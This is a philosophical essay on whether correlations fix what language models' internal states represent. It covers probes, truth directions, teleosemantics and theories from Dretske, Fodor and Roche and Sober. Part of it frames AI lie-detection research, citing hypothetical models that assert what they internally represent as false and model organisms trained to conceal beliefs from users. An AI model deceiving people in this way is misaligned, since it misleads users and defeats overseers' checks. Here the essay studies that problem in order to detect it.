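# Can correlations fix what the internal states of AI systems refer to and when they are true?

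## What it means for an internal state to refer or to be true

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next, and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside these programs. They often report that a pattern of internal activity represents a city, the position of a piece on a game board, or the truth of a statement. Philosophers describe thoughts and brain states in the same terms, and have argued for decades about what makes a physical state be about one thing and not another. They call the theory of this metasemantics.

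Interpretability researchers make claims such as "the model represents this statement as false, but asserts it." Tests of AI honesty rely on claims like this. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition under which a liar makes a false statement while believing it to be false. So a lie detector for AI systems has to assess the model's internal state as well as its output.

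Four things must hold for the claim to be true. Something inside the model must do the representing, and philosophers call that something the vehicle. The vehicle must have a content, which is what it represents. The content must have truth conditions: some ways the world could be would make it true, and others would make it false. And the sentence that the model prints must conflict with the content. (Calling the model a liar takes more than this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that a liar must be able to make statements and hold beliefs, and that it is highly controversial whether any AI system does either.)

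Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that developers train to claim that the sky is green. The model may still have an internal state with the content that the sky is blue, in which case it asserts something it represents as false. Training may instead have replaced that state with one whose content is that the sky is green, so that the model is simply wrong. Or training may have installed a direct link from question to answer, which they call a "conditioned reflex", with no state that has either content. The output is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart, and they need a reason for assigning a particular content to what they find.

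### Inside a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence, adds a likely one and repeats the process. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the most likely continuation of "To be or not to" is "be".

The model turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list based on the token's context. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Because a list of numbers also defines a point in a space with many dimensions, researchers speak of directions in activation space.

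Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the next token in a corpus that may contain trillions of words. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its responses, so that it holds a conversation and, they hope, answers honestly.

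A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". Researchers can collect its activations on many sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. Millière and Buckner stress that this result is only correlational, because the rest of the model might not use that information.

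Steering and related interventions address that gap. In steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and see how the output changes. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) pushed activations along directions that their probes had identified with truth. The models then treated false statements as true and vice versa. Erasing information can serve the same purpose. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) removed information about grammatical number, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

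### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers tend to write "feature" where a philosopher would write "representation", but they use the word both for things inside a network and for what those things represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) use "feature" for something inside the network when they write that "features are connected by weights", but for parts of a dog when they describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads". Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use it for things such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

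A representation's vehicle is the thing that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is the lines on the paper and the content is the territory. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be the activity of a single unit, and the content might be a dog's head. A researcher can find the vehicle without knowing the content. If nearly all the dogs in her pictures are fluffy, she may know exactly which direction in activation space responds to pictures of dogs and still not know whether the model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

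In machine learning, "representation" can also be used loosely to mean any pattern of activations between input and output, whether or not the pattern has the function of standing for something. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) think this use is harmless until someone draws a philosophical conclusion from it. Their example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who measured which inputs different models treat as similar. They found that these patterns of similarity grow more alike as models get bigger and better, and proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. But two models can organise their inputs in the same way without anything determining what either model's states are about. The measurement may also be less reliable than it looked. Gröger and colleagues (2026), whose work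 Landau and Keren discuss, argue that chance correlations increase as models grow. When they controlled for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, though a more local kind remained.

### Reference, truth and error

A representation can have parts with contents of their own. In a representation that Paris is the capital of France, one part may stand for Paris and another for the property of being the capital of France. Reference is the relation between such a part and the particular object or property it is about. The whole representation also has truth conditions, since it is true if Paris is the capital and false if it is not. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, complain that talk of "features" blurs the difference between representing objects or properties and representing whole facts. They treat it as an open question whether and how models build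 the second kind of representation from the first. The difference matters for the claim about the false statement, because a direction that responds to mentions of Paris might refer to Paris but could not be true or false.

Whether a representation is true depends on both its content and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine, because a belief that today is hot might have a different truth value on the same day. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), we must likewise map a sentence to a proposition before we can assess whether it is true.

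To find a truth direction in a model, along which activations for true statements separate from those for false ones, a researcher sorts the statements using her own knowledge of what they mean and how the world is. Finding this direction does not show that the model's state has the content "this is false", or any content. The direction could still be useful, whatever its content, as long as the correlation held. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical feature that responds differently to true and false statements, whoever produced them, and notes that it would help a lie detector.

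Representing something is also different from believing it. According to the representational theory of mind, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, someone who believes that Elvis is dead and someone who fears it stand in different relations to representations with the same content. Similarly, a model that processes a sentence from a novel might represent what the sentence describes without taking it to be true.

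A theory of content also has to allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a state's content does not fit how things are. The crudest causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it, does not allow for this. Suppose that Joan glimpses a small fox and mistakenly forms the belief she usually forms when she sees a cat. Because a fox has now caused the belief, the theory implies that the belief cannot be about cats alone and that its content is something like "a cat or a small fox is present". That content is true, so the theory does not count Joan's belief as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

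The same thing can happen with a truth direction. Suppose that activations along it respond to a popular myth just as they do to true statements. One researcher concludes that the model mistakenly represents the myth as true. Another concludes that the direction represents what people commonly say rather than what is true. The first researcher can be right only if there is a standard that the state can fail to meet. If a state's content is simply whatever activates it, there is no such standard, and no state can be in error.

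Probes and interventions do not supply that standard, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge. In the grammar example, they can establish that a state carries information about number and that the model uses it. Whether the state can be wrong about number depends on what it is supposed to carry information about. To settle that, many theorists appeal to the state's function, which it may have acquired through a history of selection or learning. Once the function is specified, researchers can run more tests. Suppose the model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" from the activations, shift the activations until it reads "singular", and see whether the model then produces a singular verb. If it does, they have evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. This is a good test, but it assumes a standard of correctness and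 so cannot establish one.

### Three neighbouring questions

Whether a model is conscious is a separate question from whether its states have content. Cognitive scientists routinely posit representations in the early visual cortex that are part of a person's processing but not of their conscious thought. However, some philosophers, including Katalin Farkas and David Pitt, hold that the felt character of conscious thought is the only conceptual content, so on their view an unconscious machine would have none. Correlational theories, which derive content from what a state correlates with, and teleosemantic theories, which derive it from functions, do not require consciousness for content.

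Understanding is also a separate question from representation, and researchers use the word "understanding" in different ways. Some say a system understands a task only if it can still do it when the wording changes, and language models often fail on trivial variations of problems they can solve. These failures show limited competence, but they don't settle whether a given internal state represents something, because a system can represent the relevant facts and still use them badly.

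Readers can easily confuse the question of whether a model's internal states refer to anything with the question of whether the words it prints do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the claim in its title. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reply to this kind of scepticism with Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a speaker who knows little about a person, or has mostly false beliefs about them, can still refer to them by picking up the name from a community that uses it. A model trained on human text might pick up names in the same way. But a book contains meaningful sentences without having any inner states that represent what they describe. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that an account of inherited reference does not yet explain what internal organisation lets that reference guide what a model does. So a model's words could refer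 even if the activations behind them referred to nothing, and in that case the words' reference would not help a lie detector that works on activations.

### The question about correlations

Philosophers who study content ask what makes a state a representation at all, and what gives it one content rather than another. Most of the debate has been about the second question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories. The question about correlations is mainly a version of the second. If an internal state correlates with some condition of the world, and the correlation explains why the system succeeds at what it does, does this settle which object, property or proposition the state is about?

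A language model's internal state that correlates with facts about Paris also correlates with the token "Paris" and with the sentences in which people mention the city. Any of these correlations might help explain why the model predicts well. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) asks whether models represent real things or only "shallow" linguistic contents, and argues that representing the world is a live empirical possibility for models trained on text alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more guarded, holding that a mapping from internal states to a state of affairs does not show that the model represents it. If the facts support several contents equally well, the content is indeterminate. Daniel Dennett accepts such indeterminacy even for people. He holds that when two very different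 assignments of beliefs explain someone's behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which is right.

Much practical work would still be useful if correlations could not fix what internal states refer to or when they are true. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors will help auditors catch bad behaviour, even if they respond to something merely correlated with lying. The "strong hope" is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A reliable correlation is enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope also depends on what the detected state represents.

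Evidence on the question comes from several sources. Philosophers have built theories that privilege some correlations over others, and have tested them on simple cases such as a frog snapping at flies. A model's training history is evidence about what its states have the function of tracking. Experiments on small models of board games let researchers compare internal states with a subject matter they know completely. To test truth probes, researchers can change the form of the statements, for example by negating them, and see whether the probes still give the right answers. To test lie detectors, they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, such as concealing what they believe about a user. Cooney and colleagues themselves point out that experimenters must already have some way of detecting the lie to show that a model organism holds the belief it denies.

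## Can correlation alone settle what a state is about?

Under the simplest correlational theory, frequencies alone would settle what an internal state is about. A researcher would record when the state occurs and what the world is like at those times, and would identify its content from that record. She would not need to know what the state is for or how the rest of the system uses it.

Correlations need some processing before they can settle what a state is about. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, points out that reference runs in one direction, since the word "dog" refers to dogs but dogs don't refer to the word. The usual measures of correlation are symmetrical, so theorists mostly work with conditional probabilities, which do have a direction. If R is the presence of an internal state and X is a condition of the world, Pr(X | R) is the probability that X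 holds given that the state is present, and Pr(R | X) is the probability that the state is present given that X holds. These can differ greatly. A smoke alarm that goes off at every fire, but also whenever someone makes toast, has a high Pr(alarm | fire) and a low Pr(fire | alarm).

### From probabilities to contents

The philosopher Fred Dretske published the best-known early theory of this kind in 1981. In his own summary, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes a signal's content as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in some lawful way. His formula is that R carries the information that X if and only if, given certain background conditions,

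Pr(X | R) = 1, while Pr(X) < 1.

The second half excludes conditions that were certain anyway. The first half is very demanding, because hardly any two things in nature occur together without exception. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. The first half also rules out misrepresentation, because if a state can represent X only when X is certain to hold, it can never represent X when X is false.

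Dretske responded by applying the formula only to a learning period. During that period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the pupil's state, so the state comes to mean "dog". If a fox sets it off later, the pupil has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports Jerry Fodor's objection that if the pupil had seen a fox just before the training ended, the fox would have set off the state too, so the training fits the content "dog or fox" just as well as "dog". The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach the pupil about dogs, because that intention is itself a state with content, and the theory was supposed to explain where content comes from.

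Later theorists gave up the requirement of certainty. The weakest replacement is probability raising, on which a state R means X if and only if Pr(X | R) > Pr(X). This allows for error, since R can make X more probable even when X is false. But it gives almost every state far too many contents. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, note that activity in someone's photoreceptors raises the probability that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

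A theory can give a state R a single content by comparing candidates and choosing the best. One version chooses what R best indicates, the X with the highest Pr(X | R). Another chooses what best triggers R, the X with the highest Pr(R | X). Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999) is of the second type, though he restricts it to terms for natural kinds, such as species. Suppose a mental symbol occurs on four of a person's six encounters with one kind of animal, and on all three encounters with another. Rupert's theory implies that the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often.

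Marius Usher (2001) adds the requirement that, for a state R to represent X, no other state may indicate X better than R does. This explains why a general "mammal" state does not represent dogs, even if dogs set it off more reliably than any other animal does. A more specific "dog" state indicates dogs better, because it makes the presence of a dog more probable.

### An invented truth direction

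An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A researcher runs 1,000 statements through a language model and records whether a certain internal state R is on for each one. Half of the statements are true, and half are widely asserted, meaning that people often repeat them. Most of the true statements are also widely asserted.

| Statements | Number | R is on |
|---|---|---|
| True and widely asserted | 450 | 430 |
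| True and rarely asserted | 50 | 15 |
| False and widely asserted | 50 | 40 |
| False and rarely asserted | 450 | 15 |

R is on for 500 of the 1,000 statements. The next table scores four candidate contents. "Overall agreement" is the share of statements on which R is on and the condition holds, or R is off and the condition does not hold.

| Candidate content X | Pr(X given R) | Pr(R given X) | Overall agreement |
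|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Widely asserted | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| True or widely asserted | **0.97** | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| True and widely asserted | 0.86 | **0.956** | 0.91 |

Of the four candidate contents, R best indicates "true or widely asserted". Statements that are both true and widely asserted trigger R most reliably, and R agrees best overall with "widely asserted". Three reasonable rules therefore give three different contents for the same state and the same data, and none of them gives "true". Dretske's formula gives R none of the four contents, because no score in the first column reaches 1, while probability raising gives it all four.

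The first two rules are also biased in opposite directions. Choosing the condition that R best indicates tends to favour vaguer contents, because a weaker condition is never less probable than a stronger one that entails it. Choosing the condition that best triggers R tends to favour narrower contents. If R happened to respond to every true, widely asserted statement about geography, but not to every such statement on other subjects, the narrower condition would beat "true and widely asserted".

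Overall agreement avoids both tendencies, because it penalises misses as well as false alarms. It is also close to how researchers usually score a probe. However, the frequencies do not themselves single it out as the rule that fixes content, and it is only as good as the set of statements. Suppose the researcher had left out the 100 statements on which truth and wide assertion come apart. On the remaining 900, all four candidates sort the statements identically, and each agrees with R in 865 cases, or 96.1%. She would report an excellent truth probe, and nothing in her data would tell her otherwise. (Tests of real probes have to include statements that separate the candidates for this reason.)

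### The disjunction and distality problems

The best-known version of the disjunction problem, which Joan's fox illustrated earlier, is Fodor's from 1984. He argued that a state set off by foxes as well as dogs correlates better with "dog or fox" than with "dog", so a correlational theory implies that the state is about the disjunction. Roche and Sober reply in *Disjunction and Distality* that this depends on what "correlates" means. If it means having a high Pr(X | R), Fodor is right. But the standard statistical correlation coefficient also depends on how common each condition is, and the disjunction does not always score higher on it. In the invented example, the coefficient is 0.88 for "widely asserted" and 0.84 for "true or widely asserted".

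The distality problem is the problem of explaining which link in a causal chain a state is about. When someone sees a dog, the dog produces a pattern of light on the retina, which produces activity in early visual areas, which produces the state that supposedly means "dog". The state correlates with every link, so a theory has to explain why it is about the dog and not about the retinal pattern. The chain is longer for a language model, since people's writing, the input tokens and the model's first layers all lie between Paris and the state that supposedly means "Paris".

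Roche and Sober describe the disjunction problem as a choice among conditions that hold at the same time, and the distality problem as a choice among earlier and later events. A theory might solve one without the other. They use the name "hard problem" for the task of solving both.

### Why the simple rules fail the hard problem

Roche and Sober consider theories that use only a set of possible causes of a state and the probabilities connecting those causes to the state. They list eight such theories, but two are equivalent, because the state raises the probability of a cause exactly when the cause raises the probability of the state. That leaves seven.

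| R means X if and only if | Can handle disjunction | Can handle distality |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(X given R) = 1 | No | No |
| Pr(R given X) = 1 | Yes | No |
| R raises the probability of X | Yes | No |
| X has the highest Pr(X given R) | No | Yes |
| X has the highest Pr(R given X) | Yes | No |
| X has the largest rise, Pr(X given R) − Pr(X) | Yes | No |
| X gives R the largest rise, Pr(R given X) − Pr(R) | Yes | No |

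The paper models the disjunction problem with two conditions, X and Y, that never hold together, and a state that sometimes occurs with each. In the invented example, X could be "true" and Y could be "false but widely asserted". The state's content is X, Y or "X or Y". A theory can handle the problem if it selects X alone under at least one assignment of probabilities.

For the distality problem, they assume a chain in which a distant cause leads to X, X leads to a nearer cause C, and C leads to R. Each link raises the probability of the later ones and "screens off" the earlier ones, so once we know whether C occurred, learning whether X occurred doesn't change the probability of R. A theory again passes if it selects X under some assignment of probabilities.

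These are low bars. The assignment doesn't have to be realistic, and Roche and Sober call clearing them only "a minor victory". They show that most of the theories can handle disjunction by using an assignment in which X always brings about R, while the rival Y makes R *less* likely than it would otherwise be. This is like a dog-detecting state that foxes tend to switch off, which is not a very worrying case.

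Two theories fail even this test. The first requires X to be certain given R, so it cannot select X if R sometimes occurs with Y. The second selects whatever R best indicates, so it always selects "X or Y" over X, because "X or Y" is always more probable given R.

The failures on distality are more interesting, and a little algebra shows where they come from. Because C screens off X from R,

Pr(R | X) = Pr(C | X) × Pr(R | C) + Pr(not-C | X) × Pr(R | not-C).

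So Pr(R | X) is a weighted average of Pr(R | C) and a smaller number, and must be lower than Pr(R | C). A dog can't trigger the state more reliably than the retinal pattern through which it acts. On any theory that takes the content to be the most reliable trigger, the content will therefore be the nearer cause. The two theories that take it to be whatever gives the largest rise in probability fail for a similar reason, because some of the association is lost at every link. If raising the probability is enough, every link in the chain counts as a content, and none is singled out.

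Only the theory that R is about what it best indicates avoids this problem, because Pr(X | R) depends partly on how common X is. In Roche and Sober's example, X, the more distant condition, holds about 25% of the time and the nearer cause about 15%. Given R, these probabilities rise to 68% and 63%. X is still more probable because it was more common to begin with, although R is much more closely tied to the nearer cause. But this theory already failed the disjunction test, so no theory in the table passes both tests.

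Combining the theories does not help. Seven theories can be joined by "and" in 120 ways and by "or" in another 120. Roche and Sober go through all 240 combinations and find none that solves both problems. A theory made with "and" allows X only if all its parts do. If one part is the theory of what R best indicates, that part will never select X over "X or Y". If one part selects the best trigger, the largest rise in probability or a Pr(R | X) of 1, it will never select X over the nearer cause. The one remaining "and" combination joins certainty with probability raising, and it fails on disjunction because certainty does. A theory made with "or" can't exclude a rival that any one of its parts allows.

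One proposed repair treats each formula as only a sufficient condition for content, or only a necessary one. Sufficient conditions never rule out any content, and the necessary conditions fail in the same pattern as before. Another repair replaces the formulas with the correlation coefficient, or with a measure based on mutual information, which is how much one set of alternatives reveals about another on average. Both measures handle the disjunction problem but fail on the distality problem.

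The third repair is the one they think has some promise. It measures how strongly R supports X in a different way, and selects the X for which

Pr(X | R)² − Pr(X)²

is largest. Surprisingly, this passes both tests. The expression equals the rise in X's probability multiplied by the sum of its probability before and after, so it gives extra credit to common conditions, and this can let a distant condition beat a nearer one.

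Roche and Sober do not believe this formula is the true theory of content. They find it strange-looking and ask why the probabilities should be squared rather than cubed. The formula also fails a harder version of the disjunction problem, in which X and Y both make R more likely, as dogs and foxes presumably do. When both probabilities rise, the rise for "X or Y" is the sum of the two, so the formula always selects the disjunction. This happens in the invented example, where the formula gives 0.638 for "true or widely asserted", 0.634 for "widely asserted" and 0.542 for "true".

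So their result leaves open whether some function of probabilities could work. They compare the search for one to a research programme in biology, which nobody should abandon because its first few hypotheses failed. That seems fair, but even if a formula passed every test, the question they raise about squaring would remain. There are indefinitely many functions of a table of probabilities, and someone who says that one of them fixes what a state means needs a reason for choosing it that doesn't simply come from already knowing which contents we want.

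### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he developed in several versions from 1987, drops frequencies and looks at the laws behind them. Foxes set off the "dog" state only because they look like dogs, and dogs set it off. If dogs stopped doing so, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped setting it off, because people got better at telling them apart, dogs would carry on. The fox connection depends on the dog connection and not the other way round, and Fodor holds that the state means whatever lies at the bottom of this structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state means X if three conditions hold:

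1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, its doing so depends on Xs causing it, and not vice versa.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

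Fodor's theory suggests asking whether popular falsehoods switch on the invented state R only because truths do, or whether truths switch it on only because they are the sort of thing people repeat. We can't tell from the 1,000 statements, because they record what happened and not what would happen if one of the connections were broken. The theory therefore depends on causal facts that go beyond correlation.

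Other causes are a problem for this account, though. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a microelectrode could directly trigger almost any brain state. That connection does not depend on dogs, so the second condition would hardly ever be met. Steering a language model is a close parallel, because a researcher can write the relevant activations into the network whether or not a true statement has ever produced them.

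Distality is also a problem again. Suppose that dogs affect the state only through a single retinal pattern. If dogs came to look different, the pattern would still set off the state, but dogs would not. If the pattern stopped setting it off, dogs would stop too. So the dog connection depends on the pattern connection, and the theory implies that the state means the retinal pattern. In reality, dogs affect the state through many patterns and sounds. Breaking any one of these connections leaves the others intact, so there may be no connection that all the others depend on, and hence no content.

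The theory also has difficulty with things that people cannot tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are two minerals that people once took to be one substance, jade. Neither could cause a state unless the other could too, so the dependence runs both ways and the theory does not let the state mean either of them.

The objection that seems most serious to methodical naturalists is that the dependence itself needs explaining. A brain state is a set of chemical events, and it is not obvious why foxes should be able to cause those events only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs. But the dependence was supposed to explain the state's meaning, so this explanation is circular.

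### A defence of correlation

Some philosophers think that critics have made too much of misrepresentation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief's content is whatever it positively correlates with, then false beliefs are obviously possible. Two things can be positively correlated and still sometimes occur apart. In the invented example, R raises the probability of truth from 0.5 to 0.89, but it is also on for 55 false statements, which are errors if R means "true".

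This is correct, and it shows that some correlational theories allow for error. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* gives a fuller version of the defence, which adds two arguments.

One is about evolution. Imagine a frog that lives among flies and BB pellets. A "safe" frog only ever believes "that's a fly or a pellet" when it sees either, so it is never wrong, but it eats everything. A "risky" frog tries to tell them apart, sometimes gets it wrong, and eats only what it takes to be flies. Let *b* be the benefit of eating a fly and *c* the cost of eating a pellet. Let *f* and *p* be the probabilities that a fly or a pellet is present, *e*₁ the chance that the risky frog takes a fly for a pellet, and *e*₂ the chance that it takes a pellet for a fly. The risky frog does better if and only if

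*c* × *p* × (1 − *e*₂) > *b* × *f* × *e*₁.

The left side is the harm the risky frog avoids by leaving pellets alone, and the right side is the benefit it misses by passing up flies. If pellets are five times as common as flies and eating one does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good, the risky frog does better even if it misidentifies both nearly every time. So selection can favour organisms whose beliefs are often false. But the argument starts from the assumption that one frog's belief has the content "fly" and the other's "fly or pellet". It gives a reason to expect error-prone contents in nature, but does not explain how a frog's state comes to have such a content.

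The other argument is about evidence. Roche and Sober treat hypotheses about a state's content as models of what causes it, and compare them with the Akaike Information Criterion. This score measures how well a model fits the data and subtracts a point for each adjustable parameter, because models with many parameters tend to fit noise and predict badly. A model on which only flies cause the frog's state has one parameter. A model on which ten different retinal patterns cause it, each to a different degree, has ten. Suppose the data have a probability of 0.1 on the first model and 0.9 on the second. The first still scores higher, −3.3 against −10.1, because it has nine fewer parameters. So a scientist can have grounds for preferring the distant cause, the fly, to the retinal patterns.

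Those grounds depend on how one writes the rival model. Roche and Sober note that if the ten retinal patterns all raise the probability of the state by the same amount, the retinal model needs only one parameter and has the better score, −1.1, though they think the ten-parameter version is often more realistic. They are also not trying to explain what makes a content the right one. To get from causes to contents, they assume that a state means X exactly when X is a positive causal factor, which means that X raises the probability of the state when other causal factors are held fixed, but they do not claim that this assumption is an adequate theory.

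The invented example shows why it would not be. Among widely asserted statements, R is on for 96% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Among rarely asserted statements, it is on for 30% of the true ones and 3% of the false ones. Truth and wide assertion are therefore each correlated with R being on when the other is held fixed. If these correlations are causal, both are positive causal factors and R has both contents. When a popular myth switches R on, R then misrepresents the myth as true but correctly represents it as widely asserted. The defence shows that a correlational theory can allow for error, but it does not settle whether R is in error in a case like this.

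Isaac avoids having to choose by treating a signal's content as the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities, with an entry log[Pr(X | R) / Pr(X)] for every condition X. In base 2, R's list would include 0.83 for "true" and 0.91 for "widely asserted", and neither alone would be the content. He offers this as an account of natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire, and it suits them well. Smoke without fire is not an error, because the smoke did make fire more probable. By the same reasoning, R is not in error when it responds to a myth. Isaac suggests that a mismatch could arise if the probabilities changed over time, so that a signal no longer shifted them as it used to, but he leaves this for future work. A lie detector, however, needs a state whose content is that this particular statement is false.

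### What else correlation leaves out

Artiga and Sebastián raise four difficulties for recent theories of this kind, mainly Usher's and similar ones. One is distality, which they illustrated with an example before Roche and Sober gave their proof. Neuroscientists generally take activity in the fusiform face area to represent faces. But that activity should normally correlate even better with earlier activity in the thalamus, which passes visual signals on, so the theories imply that the activity represents another part of the brain instead of faces. Chris Eliasmith, who defends a similar theory, proposes to exclude anything connected to the state by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still allows the state to represent photons or "face-looking things", and that it wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body. The proposal is also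 circular if computations are defined as operations on representations, as many people define them.

Another difficulty is that a state can have more than one content, and several states can share the same content. Different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in the eye, and it seems natural to say that this response represents either mixture. But if one mixture is even slightly better at triggering it, a theory that says a state represents its best trigger implies that the response represents only that mixture. Usher's second requirement causes the reverse problem. Someone may both see and hear where an object is going, with one network for each sense. The requirement implies that the network that indicates the path less well does not represent it at all. Rupert suggests treating roughly equal scores as a tie, so that a state can have two contents. But then a state that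 responds about equally to two things will count as ambiguous, when the system may just be confusing one with the other.

Critics also object that the theories explain at most why a state means one thing rather than another, not why it means anything at all. Everything with causes and effects carries information, but most of these things are not representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that this objection is serious, because any theory that gives sufficient conditions for having a certain content also explains why the state has content. That reply works only if the conditions exclude things that aren't representations. Almost anything that has causes has a best trigger, so the best-trigger theory seems to count puddles and rust as representations unless its defenders add a further condition.

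Their remaining difficulty is about error. Some droneflies have evolved to look like honeybees, and predators that have learned to avoid bees avoid them too. Suppose that real bees come to look slightly less typical, so that droneflies set off the predator's state more reliably than bees do. On a theory of the best trigger, the state now means "dronefly". Artiga and Sebastián add that on such theories, killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. This second objection applies better to theories of what a state best indicates, since the chance that a bee sets off the state doesn't depend on how many bees there are. The first objection still holds, because a predator whose state meant "dronefly" would be turning down harmless food for no reason, whereas one whose state means "bee", or "dangerous insect", is making an understandable mistake. This argument relies on what the state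 does for the predator, and Artiga and Sebastián suggest that theories of content should be based on a state's function as well as, or perhaps instead of, its correlations.

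## Picking out the correlations that explain successful behaviour

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. According to the etiological theory of functions, this is because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, and so explains why animals still have hearts. Teleosemantic theories apply the same idea to internal states. A state correlates with many conditions, but only some of these correlations helped an animal's ancestors survive or helped the animal itself learn. On these theories, the state's content depends only on those correlations.

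Functions also provide a standard of correctness, which frequencies alone do not. A diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when a fly is present and still occur when there is no fly.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually test these theories with the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves across the frog's field of vision, a state of its visual system makes it shoot out its tongue. In the frog's normal surroundings most such things are flies, so it usually gets a meal. But it will also snap at a passing BB pellet.

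History rules out the content "fly or pellet", because even if pellets sometimes set off the state in the frog's ancestors, eating them never helped a frog to survive. But history seems to support "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" and "food" equally well. As *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) explains, the frog detects small, dark, moving things in order to detect flies, and detects flies in order to get food. Each of these facts helps explain why the mechanism survived.

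Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. "Horizontal" indeterminacy is the distality problem, such as whether the frog's internal state refers to the fly or to the pattern of light the fly casts on the retina. "Vertical" indeterminacy concerns properties of a single thing, such as being a fly, being small and being nutritious. The frog's typical meal has all of these properties, whereas the candidates in the disjunction problem, such as dog and fox, apply on different occasions.

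### Millikan and Neander on the frog

Ruth Millikan starts with the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the mechanism that controls the tongue. The state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job the way it did when it helped the frog's ancestors. The tongue's job is to get the frog fed, which does not depend on what the food looks like, so the state represents food.

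This deals well with horizontal indeterminacy. Artiga points out that once the state has occurred, the presence of food explains whether the frog catches a meal, and the light on the retina adds nothing to that explanation. Vertical indeterminacy is harder for Millikan, because a successful meal depends on many things. She restricts content to what must appear in the "least detailed" explanation of the consumer's success, which excludes background conditions such as gravity. But Artiga doubts that this also excludes the prey being small enough to catch or not being poisonous.

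Karen Neander makes a similar objection using male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase helped to pass on a male's genes only if the female was fertile, lived long enough to lay eggs and had viable offspring. So Millikan's theory seems to imply that a male misrepresents a healthy female if a bat is about to eat her. Millikan replies that a state's content must also be something the system producing the state can detect, but Manolo Martínez argues that animals generally can detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense. David Papineau instead limits the content to what the consumer needs for the job it does on its own, which for the frog is catching flying insects. Bergman asks why that job isn't catching *non-poisonous* flying insects, since the frog has no other system that checks for poison.

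On Neander's own theory, a state represents what it has the function of being caused by, and the frog's state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is working as it evolved to, and she finds it strange to call this an error. People often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with them, but she thinks this is because they learn and draw inferences, whereas the frog's response is presumably hard-wired. Her best evidence is that certain cells in the toad's brain respond to moving, worm-like things whether or not they are edible, but not to food that doesn't look like that.

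Neander's theory has the opposite difficulty from Millikan's. The pattern of light on the retina also causes the frog's state, and is a more immediate cause than the small, dark thing. Neander has proposed a way to exclude the pattern of light, but Bergman cites several critics who think her proposal fails.

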